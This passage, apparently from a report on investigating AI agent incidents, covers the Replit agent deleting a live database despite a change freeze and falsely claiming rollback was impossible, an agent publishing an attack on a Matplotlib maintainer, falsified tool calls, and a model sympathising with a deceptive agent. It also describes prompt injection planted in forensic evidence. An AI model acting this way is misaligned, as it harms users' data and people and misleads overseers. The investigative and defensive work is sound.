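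Longer delegation chains are even less certain. If the agent passes the task to a subagent with its own identity, the new token can list the subagent as the current actor and the main agent in a second `act` entry nested inside the first. Jones and colleagues treat these earlier actors as information only, and systems must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

Two proposals address gaps in the standard. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking an actor chain across several token exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors, so a token may not show whether `support-agent` is an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person.

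Delegation also affects the emergency response, because a token exchange doesn't tie the new token's validity to the old one's. Cancelling Hale's original token may leave the agent's token working until it expires, so responders should check both.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Even a perfect identity record leaves open whether the agent followed its owner or a stranger. The difficulty comes from the way a model receives text:

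1. The harness gives each message a role label, such as system, user, assistant or tool.
2. The provider's server joins the messages into one text, with markers for where each begins and which role it has.
3. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (which have nothing to do with access tokens) and replaces each with a number.
4. The model processes the whole sequence and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Any earlier token can affect the result.

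The markers that show each message's role are tokens in the same sequence as the messages themselves. Developers train models to give a system message more weight than a tool result, but this is a learned tendency, and a model may still follow an instruction in a tool result. Databases allow a firmer separation because a programmer can send the command and a customer's text separately, and the database will then treat the text as data even if it looks like a command.

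In the support agent's trace, the second model call had 3,480 input tokens. They might have been arranged like this:

| Tokens | Content | Role label | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,860 | Standing instructions and list of tools | System | The retailer |
| 2,861 to 2,900 | Request to handle the ticket | User | The retailer's ticket software |
| 2,901 to 2,930 | Call to open the ticket | Assistant | The model |
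| 2,931 to 3,050 | Complaint | Tool | The customer |
| 3,051 to 3,480 | Pasted notice | Tool | Unknown |

No person typed the message labelled "user". The complaint and the notice have the same label because they arrived in one tool result, but the customer may have written only the complaint.

Investigators therefore need to preserve the text as the agent read it. A link to the ticket isn't enough, because if the customer removes the notice on Wednesday, someone who opens the ticket on Thursday will find a harmless complaint and may conclude that the agent acted on its own initiative. Web pages change too, and a harness may shorten a page or include text that a browser hides. The safest record is the exact text that entered the context, with its source, the time and a hash.

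Goli wants this record to show where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision or entered memory. Software can log all of this except influence, which an investigator has to infer.

Role labels also need checking, because they show only how the harness classified a message. In OpenClaw, a message labelled as the user's in a subagent's session may come from the parent agent. If so, the parent's transcript should contain the tool call that started the subagent, and the session index may name the parent. Telegram messages have a header with the time and the sender's name and account number. If a message labelled as the user's lacks this header in a session that otherwise ran through Telegram, the investigator should look for another source.

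### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts software development online. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live production database, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to Lemkin's company, SaaStr.

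An intrusion investigator would have found few signs of an intrusion. Development and production shared one database, so the agent had full access to the live data and had been working with it for days. It didn't need to steal a password, install malware or switch accounts.

There is good evidence that no outsider deleted the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the company's agent had deleted it, and Replit could check its own logs. The freeze is evidence against Lemkin having asked for the deletion. There is no public sign of injected text, but nobody has published everything the agent read.

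That leaves two explanations. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, which would be easy to do with a shared database, or it may have known the data was live and deleted it anyway, on its own initiative. The command and the messages just before it might show which happened, but the public has seen only what Lemkin posted.

Much of the coverage relied on the agent's confession instead. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running commands without permission and to "panicking" when its queries returned no results. AI Investigations classifies such statements as artifacts rather than testimony.

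The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a report in The Register. Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked. Given that false claim, there is little reason to trust the agent's claim that it panicked, which nobody can check.

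SaaStr calls the agent's false claim about rollbacks a lie. However, TechTarget quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr also lists this among the causes. An agent without the documentation could give a wrong answer without trying to deceive. The missing documentation doesn't explain the fake data and reports that Lemkin says the agent had produced earlier, which also make its other records harder to trust.

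People's accounts need checking too. According to SaaStr, Lemkin warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. But The Register quotes him mentioning eleven such warnings just after he describes the agent inventing a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about fake data. The transcript would show what he told the agent not to do.

The rollback could have destroyed that transcript, because rollbacks also revert the "AI conversation context", according to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack. Anyone in Lemkin's position should export the conversation and copy the damaged database before restoring anything.

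NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". In June 2026, AI Investigations still listed no published investigation of the case. The shared database is well established as a cause because both companies describe it and Replit began separating development from production within days. The reason the agent ran the command is still unknown.

### The Matplotlib attack

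In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Willison (2026) thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a policy that requires human contributors. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

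This incident, too, lacked the usual signs of an intrusion. The agent published on its own blog through its own account on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers share code. The main questions were who ran the agent and whether that person had ordered the attack.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh analyses the account's public activity. The account was active for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack appeared about eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

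The agent's own statements were little help. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the attack to stop arguing with maintainers. But the same comment gave the agent's own name as the operator's, as if it had deployed itself.

Six days after the attack, someone anonymously claimed to be the operator. They described an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine that used scheduled jobs for almost everything and got very short messages from its owner. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not". Because that word reverses the meaning, investigators should be able to ask about it in an interview rather than guess.

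The Shamblog sets out three explanations, with Shambaugh's personal odds:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without direction (75%).
- The operator ordered or approved it (20%).
- A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand (5%).

Shambaugh was the victim, but he gives the evidence for each explanation, including those he thinks unlikely. Much of it counts against the third, because a person could hardly have kept up 59 hours of regular activity or researched and written the long posts so quickly. It does much less to separate the first two. If an operator had sent one message in the eighth hour and left the agent to do the rest, the public activity would look the same.

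It is also unclear who wrote some of the agent's instructions. Its personality file, SOUL.md, included the line "Don't stand down," an instruction to push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and an invitation to edit the file. The operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The instruction to stand firm might have come from the operator, from the agent, or indirectly from strangers' posts. Earlier versions of the file or a transcript of the agent's edits could help settle this.

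The operator has the best evidence, and could have altered it. Model providers might have independent copies of the agent's requests, but The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that one operator switched between several providers so that none could see everything. An investigator would have to get each provider's records before they expired.

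Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to prove control of it by sending him a unique key and then posting that key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good way to rule out impostors, but it would show only that the person controlled the account at that moment. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is similar evidence of control and doesn't reveal a name.

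AI Investigations calls attribution in this case "structurally impossible". That is probably too strong, because GitHub and the model providers may have login or payment records that a court could order them to disclose. But attribution often fails when only public evidence is available. *Incident Investigations*, a collection by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, includes two cases from October 2026 in which both the model and the operator are unknown.

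### Don't insider investigations already cover this?

Companies have long investigated employees who misuse valid access. An accountant who pays a fake supplier logs in with the right password, runs no malware and never leaves the accounting system. AI Investigations identifies insider threat research by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, as the closest existing model for investigating AI systems, partly because it separates deliberate from unintentional harm. According to the paper, nobody has yet adapted this research to AI systems.

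Much of the approach used in insider investigations carries over to agents. Insider investigators ask whether an action fitted the person's assigned work, since permission alone proves little. They look for records that the suspect couldn't edit, and they check whether someone else used the account. They also know that outsiders can deceive honest employees. An agent that follows injected text is in much the same position as a clerk who pays a forged invoice.

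Looking for a motive works poorly with agents. Investigators who suspect an employee can look for debts, a grudge or a planned move to a competitor, but an agent has no such history, so it is more useful to examine its instructions, tools and context. Interviews also work less well with agents. An employee may lie but, unlike an agent, remembers the event and can face consequences for lying.

Past conduct is also a weaker guide to an agent's behavior than to an employee's. An employee is the same person from year to year, while `support-agent` may be hundreds of simultaneous sessions running on a model that the provider replaced last week. A clean record in September is weak evidence that a session in October behaved well if the model and the text in its context have changed.

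An agent is in some ways easier to investigate than an employee. A good transcript can contain every word the agent read before it acted, a record no employer has of an employee. An investigator can also run a copy of the agent on the same input, although the result needs careful interpretation.

Insider methods still work for investigating the people around the agent. The retailer's investigator can interview the people who gave the service account its permissions, wrote the standing instructions and decided that mass deletions needed no approval. Their emails and change records may show why one support ticket could put 4,100 customers' records at risk.

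## Can an agent's decision be reproduced?

Forensic examiners check one another's findings by repeating the work. If one examiner finds a deleted file on a copy of a disk, a second should find the same file by running the same tool on the same copy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count reproducibility among the requirements that separate forensics from ordinary debugging, because forensic findings have to hold up when outsiders challenge them.

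Much of an agent investigation is reproducible. Two analysts can parse the retailer's transcript and get the same list of tool calls. The agent's decision to delete is not reproducible, because the agent may choose differently each time it gets the same ticket. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically from one run to the next.

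### Why the same input gives different results

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If two tokens' scores differ by d, the odds in favour of the higher one are e^(d/T), where T is the temperature. Between two tokens one point apart, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

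Temperature 0 doesn't make a hosted model repeatable. In a September 2025 experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

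The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The order of the additions depends partly on that size. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher, and the model then continues a different text. The retailer could preserve all its own data and still have no record of the other customers' traffic at 14:03.

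Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the routines that do the sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The fix made the server slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after tuning.

Later work has reduced the slowdown from making a model's output reproducible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving open models. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Their system removes this effect and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than a standard server. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 1%, though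 with batches of four and replies of 64 tokens, far smaller than a typical agent's workload.

These fixes help an investigation only if the provider was already using one when the incident happened. Turning one on afterwards makes the model give the same reply every time, but that reply may differ from the one it gave during the incident. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's replies.

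Silent updates, or hidden routing to a different model, can make a larger difference. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built 108 simulations of reported agent incidents. In 23 of them, older or weaker models repeated the reported mistake but five current models did not. An investigator who unknowingly tests a newer model could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent would never have made the mistake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version and settings that produced it, but no such mechanism exists yet.

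Tools and web pages change as well. If the retailer reran its agent on Wednesday against the live database, the account search would return 4,100 fewer customers, and the agent might find nothing to delete. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent on changed data tests something different from rerunning it on saved tool responses.

When several agents work together, timing adds more variation, because what one agent reads depends on what another has already written. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the start of the July 2026 incident with 70 agents on a closed network, half of which couldn't finish their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only copy of a software repository instead, none of the 70 agents posted. Because all 35 agents read other agents' posts, one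 early message may have prompted the rest, so the run is statistically closer to one observation than to 35 independent ones.

An investigator can also fail to copy all of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a model so that nothing else could vary. The restored copies had the same hashes as the originals but behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

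The restored copies agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the restoration was perfect. It is therefore important to check a replay against the records of the original run.

### Three kinds of replay

Replay means running an agent again from recorded inputs, but investigators use the word for three different tests:

| What the investigator does | What it can show | What it can't show |
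|---|---|---|
| Feeds the model's recorded replies back to the harness | Whether the harness turns those replies into the commands in the logs | Why the model gave those replies |
| Reruns the model on the recorded inputs | How often the model makes the same choice | Which input led to the choice |
| Reruns the model with one input changed | Whether that input changes how often it happens | What caused the original action |

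Feeding back recorded replies avoids most of the variation because it involves no model call. *Chronicle* (2026) replayed six recorded failures this way, 20 times each, with identical results each time. Suppose the support agent's model had asked to delete two accounts, and a bug in the harness had dropped the account numbers from the command. The replay would produce the same overbroad command each time, which would locate the fault in the harness. If the replay instead produced a command that didn't match the database log, the investigator would suspect the transcript or the version of the harness. For a group of agents, the recording must also include the order of events and their dependencies, which the method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) captures.

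An investigator can test the model's behaviour by rerunning the whole session, or by keeping everything up to the harmful step and asking the model to choose again. Wang and colleagues used the second method on 208 harmful sessions from five models, repeating each step at least five times. They classed only 14 sessions as rare slips, so most of the harmful choices were fairly repeatable. That may not hold for a real incident, which investigators notice because one session among thousands went wrong.

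The investigator has to define what counts as a repeat before rerunning the agent. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes runs that reach the same decision from those that also use the same tools or use them in the same order. For the retailer, a sensible definition is any run in which the agent issues a command that deletes accounts other than the customer's duplicates. The tools should work on an isolated copy of the database as it was before the incident, since a repeat on the live system would delete real customers' accounts.

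Of these tests, only changing one input provides evidence about causes. The pasted notice and a simple misreading are two of the five explanations for a harmful action, and the investigator could compare them by rerunning the session with and without the notice. Replacing the notice with neutral text of the same length is better than deleting it, because deleting it also shortens the context. Wang and colleagues used this kind of control for injected text. Across all their simulations, agents repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of runs without the suspected cause.

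Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other useful changes, such as repairing an earlier error, inserting a compaction summary, or attributing the same words to a different source. The retailer could try the last of these by moving the notice from the ticket to the standing instructions. If the deletion rate rises, the model is responding to the apparent source as well as the wording. They cite an experiment in which the rate at which models corrected a wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the claim's apparent source changed.

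The decisive step is hard to find because rerunning a session from one step also reruns every later step. If the investigator starts from the moment the agent opened the ticket, the model also decides again whether to delete. Opening the ticket will therefore seem to matter even if only the later decision changed the outcome. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome.

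Steps can also cause harm jointly. If a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In a synthetic case with two equal causes, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, where the true total was 0.91. Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases like this one, but joint causes are also common in more realistic tests. In 62 of the 208 sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, at least two separate changes each halved the rate of harm.

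### Rebuilding a model from memory

Investigators cannot rerun a model if its provider has retired or locked it. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Georgia Tech, addresses a related problem, in which the only copy of a model is in the memory of a running machine. Its example is a self-driving car whose model has continued to learn on the road, so the manufacturer's copy no longer matches it.

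Their tool works like this:

1. It takes an image of the computer's main memory and one of its graphics processor's memory.
2. It finds the object in main memory that describes the model's structure.
3. It follows that structure to the weights, which may be in either memory.
4. It loads the recovered model into a new program, where investigators can test it.

The tool recovered all 30 models in the evaluation. Using the recovered copies, a search that could examine the models' internals found every hidden backdoor, while a method limited to inputs and outputs found none. But the models classified images and film reviews, and the largest had about 94 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's agents.

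The tool recovered weights but not custom code, and some models won't run without that code. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recover both. They identify the public model that an unknown model is based on, work out what the unknown model's developers changed, and apply those changes to a fresh copy of the public model. This worked on 21 models, including the language model Llama 3.

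This research could help when an agent's model runs on a machine that the investigator can seize. It wouldn't help the retailer, whose model is in the memory of the provider's machines. Even a perfect copy of the weights would give varying replies to the same input.

If the original model is unavailable, testing another one can still be informative. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. But the choice of model can change the result for a particular incident, since results differed across the five models in 39 of the 108 simulations.

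### What 20 reruns can establish

Suppose the retailer's investigator reruns the session 20 times and the agent never makes the harmful deletion. The true rate could still be well above zero. If the agent makes the deletion with probability p, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

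The result is compatible with any rate up to about 14%. The Wilson interval, another common method, gives an upper bound of 16%, so the report should name the method used. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 clean runs.

A failure to reproduce the deletion is weak evidence that the transcript is wrong. If the deletion happens once in 1,000 runs, 20 reruns have a 98% chance of missing it, but a company that handles thousands of similar tickets should expect to see it occasionally. The reconstruction may also be flawed. Wang and colleagues examined 51 simulations that hadn't reproduced the harm and found that 11 lacked a product detail that the original report had left out, such as whether a chat window displays images automatically.

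Now suppose the deletion recurs in 12 of 20 runs (60%) with the pasted notice and in 1 of 20 (5%) with neutral text, a twelvefold difference. Fisher's exact test gives about a 1 in 4,600 chance of a split at least this lopsided if the notice made no difference. The notice almost certainly affects the agent's behaviour under these conditions.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from about 1.7 to 84, because the lower rate depends on a single run. One more deletion in the neutral runs would have halved the ratio to 6. The difference between the rates is easier to interpret. It is 55 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 27 to 74.

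These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and the investigator planned the comparison in advance. Twenty reruns on a deterministic server at temperature 0 would give 20 copies of one answer, which counts as one observation. Someone who tests ten harmless documents at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of wrongly implicating at least one. Wang and colleagues adjusted their results for the number of comparisons, and an investigator should do the same.

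Even a strong effect leaves some doubt about whether the notice caused the original deletion. If 100 sessions with the notice were each paired with an identical session without it, the measured rates imply about 60 deletions with the notice and 5 without it. Up to five of the 60 deletions would therefore have happened anyway, and at least 55, or 92%, would have depended on the notice. The test can't show which group the retailer's deletion belongs to. At the lower end of the interval for the ratio, the minimum share that depended on the notice drops from 92% to roughly 40%.

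These findings apply to the test conditions, which may differ from those during the incident. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the Replit deletion, running the project's tests wipes the live database because the tests and the live site share it. Agents did this in about half the runs, while all 15 runs with a separate test database kept their data. This shows that a shared database can lead an agent to delete live data during an ordinary task, but not that Replit's agent deleted the data this way. In the same simulation, two commercial coding products, Codex and Claude Code, asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each.

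The retailer's investigator can therefore report that the notice made the deletion much more likely in the tests. To say that the notice probably caused the deletion on 6 October, the investigator also needs evidence from that day, such as a delete command that selects accounts idle for more than a year.

### Is a test with varying results worthless?

A lawyer for the customer who submitted the ticket could reasonably object that a single rerun of the agent, or a video of one, proves nothing, because the agent can give different answers on different runs. Either side could keep running it until it did what they wanted and show the court only that run.

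The objection that a result can't be reproduced is much weaker against a measured rate, because another examiner can repeat the measurement. If the true deletion rate is 60%, a second set of 20 runs should produce between 8 and 16 deletions about 96% of the time. A result of two would suggest that something had changed or someone had made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues ran 15 of their simulations 30 more times with one model, every simulation that had produced harm did so again, and none of the others did.

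Forensic laboratories already use probabilistic methods. When a sample contains DNA from several people, software can calculate how much more probable the results are if a suspect contributed than if someone else did. Some of these programs use random simulation, so two runs on the same sample give slightly different figures. Laboratories measure this variation and test the software on mixtures from known contributors to find out how often its results are misleading.

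Agent reruns don't yet have that kind of support. Wang and colleagues had a different AI model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Only 6 incidents had matching results, with the harm recurring in both versions or in neither. Chance may explain much of the disagreement, because most versions were run only three times, and an action the agent takes 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of never appearing in three runs. But if independent examiners can build different tests from the same facts, repeating one examiner's test won't reveal that difference.

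The retailer's ratio of 12 also differs from a DNA ratio, which helps answer a disputed question about who left the sample. The retailer's ratio would be similarly useful if nobody knew whether the notice had been in the agent's context, but the transcript usually settles that. The remaining dispute is about what caused the agent's decision, which the ratio addresses only indirectly. The retailer also can't keep a copy of the provider's model for the other side to test, as a laboratory can with part of a DNA sample.

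## Can language models be trusted to analyse the evidence?

Investigators have to find the step that caused the harm before they can rerun it, and agent incidents often produce more text than people can read. In the July 2026 investigation, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. Reading three million tokens, or roughly 2.2 million words, would take a person about 150 hours at 250 words a minute. Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. Investigators therefore give much of the reading to language models, and then have to decide which results they can rely on.

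### Two uses in July 2026

Hugging Face ran analysis agents over its log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, but its disclosure doesn't include an error rate.

Hugging Face had first tried commercial hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

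Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. They used their $400,000 in free credits to run analysis agents, often with subagents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The team already had too much evidence to read, and now had too much analysis to check. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team didn't notice some errors for some time, and expects that others remain.

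Errors like these can affect published figures. The estimate that about 7% of transcripts contained falsified tool calls comes from a machine search that found 96 of them. The search missed several cases the team knew about, including one by the agent that founded the message board, so the true share is probably higher.

The team thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

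### Correct answers and supported findings

An analysing model can also give the right answer without having the evidence for it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using saved sessions from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents do jobs for customers of a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to list the inputs it was relying on, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record.

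The researchers selected 96 sessions without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. A fixed rule picked one action from each and one value in it, such as the account number in a transfer. In 32 sessions the rule found nothing suitable, which left 64 cases. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a packet of evidence for each case and answered three questions:

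1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, the agent opened a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and gave "in-3" as its basis. One version of the packet included the table showing that "in-3" was the bill, and the other left the table out. Sonnet answered both times that the agent had cited the bill.

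That answer is a supported finding when the table is available, because anyone can look up the label. Without the table, the right answer was that the evidence didn't settle the question, since nothing in the packet ruled out that "in-3" was some other input. The answer given was a sensible guess, because no other earlier record contained the account number, and it was correct.

In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table. The two models did this on those 28:

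| Model and packet | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported, but matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, no table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most accuracy tests would hide the problem because they would mark Sonnet's 22 lucky answers as correct. Over all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that its packet justified from 26 to 49. For Luna, the number that matched the full record rose from 43 to 49, and the number that its packet justified rose from 38 to 49.

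The guesses matter because an investigator can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Four of Sonnet's 26 guesses and nine of Luna's 21 were wrong, and they looked the same as the rest. A model's skill at searching doesn't show whether its guesses are right either. In the runs without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases.

Asking a second model is a weak check on the first. In 11 cases without the table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported answer, which happened to be right. An investigator should not have taken their agreement as confirmation, because both models were guessing.

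In an earlier round, when the packet held only the log of tool calls, both models correctly declined to answer the third question in all 64 cases. When the packet also had the text of the inputs, but still not the agent's list of them, Luna declined every time and Sonnet made six unsupported assertions. When Yun and colleagues gave the models the tool log and the agent's account of its action, but not the table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. A partial record seems more dangerous than a missing one because the model can base a guess on it.

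An ordinary program that compares text and looks up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Even with the table, the models got 15 of the 64 wrong. In some of those cases they named an extra record, and in others they declined to answer even though the packet contained the answer.

The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and each model read each packet once, with its reasoning mode off. Stronger models, or the same ones with reasoning on, may guess less. The researchers deliberately removed the tables, so the results don't show how often real evidence lacks them.

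### How well do models build timelines?

The third question in that study is a simple lookup. Building a timeline is harder, and models do worse at it. In 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT about 2,000 lines of a Plaso timeline and asked it to combine low-level entries into events such as a web search or a shutdown. Its output scored 0.13 out of 1. It scored 1.0 on one type of event when it only had to run a program that the researchers supplied, written for the job. The scoring rewarded identical wording, so the low score somewhat understates ChatGPT's performance, but a tested program clearly helped.

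*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest benchmark to an investigator's timeline. It has 69 attack scenarios with 849 steps, each tied to the log entries that support it. A model has to find the evidence, group it into steps, put the steps in order and cite the right entries. The best of six configurations got only 39.6% of the steps right at every stage. Smaller models often found evidence but left it out of their answers. Larger ones mostly used what they found but put it in the wrong order, which is a serious fault in a timeline.

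The test included GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used. With its reasoning mode on, GLM-5.2 found evidence for 97% of the steps in attacks of 16 steps or more when the logs contained little else, and 77% when the logs were closer to raw. Hugging Face had a different log and set-up, so these figures don't measure how accurate its timeline was, but they suggest that someone should check for missing steps.

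Models also tend to find little beyond what an alert already contains. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated security cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents, compared with the paper's estimate of 85% to 90% for human analysts, but found only 41.9% of the facts that required looking beyond the alert. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disk snapshots from ten compromised machines, along with a security product's alerts. The models reliably found the problems that had triggered an alert but often missed intrusions that hadn't. The best model averaged 72.4% on finding problems and planning repairs, and none did a complete job on any machine.

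Language models also often mistake harmless activity for attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models made this error a lot, though they explained the real attacks fairly accurately. Unusual names and large amounts of activity tended to trigger the false alarms. An agent doing its job can easily produce both, so false alarms may be worse in cases involving agents.

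These four benchmarks concern break-ins, and newer models will probably score higher. For now, a model's timeline is useful for deciding where to look, but it is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

### Evidence that steers the analysing model

A forensic tool that extracts files follows fixed rules regardless of what the files contain, but a language model may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction, for the same reason that the support agent may have obeyed the pasted notice. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) showed that text planted on a seized disk could change what a model reported about the disk's contents. If the examiner also lets the model write files or use the network, planted text could trigger those actions.

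The demonstrations used small models running locally, and the attacks often failed because the model never opened the planted file. Larger models complied less often. But in one run, the model followed the planted instructions even after identifying them as a possible attack, so an investigator can't rely on the model to resist such attacks.

Human reviewers can miss this too, because the examiner, the extraction software and the model don't all receive the same content. A document may contain text that a viewer doesn't display but a model processes. Breitinger and colleagues call this difference a perception gap. An examiner who reviews only the model's summary may never open the file that distorted it.

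Cutting off the network and making the evidence read-only protect the laboratory's computers, but the model can still reach a false conclusion. Access to independent evidence can make this less likely. In one demonstration, a planted note misdescribed some photographs, and the model could not check them because it could read only text. When the researchers let two models see the photographs, one reported that the note contradicted the images.

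Evidence from agent incidents is especially likely to mislead a model because it is full of instructions. A model asked to summarise the retailer's session would read the same notice that the support agent read, and its summary might then describe the loss of 4,100 records as routine enforcement of a retention policy.

### When the analysing model is also a suspect

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysing agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too critical, partly because other agents had approved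 the change.

The team saw no case of the model lying in its analysis, but doubts they would have noticed if there had been one. The model's bias towards charitable readings is better established, and it could have affected which incidents the human readers saw.

Using another developer's model would reduce the risk that the model analysing the evidence sympathises or colludes with the agent under investigation. If the transcripts are too sensitive to leave the company, investigators could run an open-weight model on the company's own machines, as Hugging Face did. Sonnet and Luna come from different developers but made the same unsupported guesses, so investigators would still need to check the records after changing models.

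### A procedure for model-assisted analysis

Breitinger and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report". In practice, that could work like this:

1. Write the questions before the model reads anything, and make them questions that a record can answer. "Which records before the delete call contain the notice?" is better than "What went wrong?"
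2. Give the model a read-only copy with no network access. Tell it that the material is evidence and contains no instructions for it, and test the set-up first with a harmless planted instruction.
3. Include any tables that link labels to records, and keep a list of exactly what the model received. An answer may be a guess from one packet and a finding from a fuller one.
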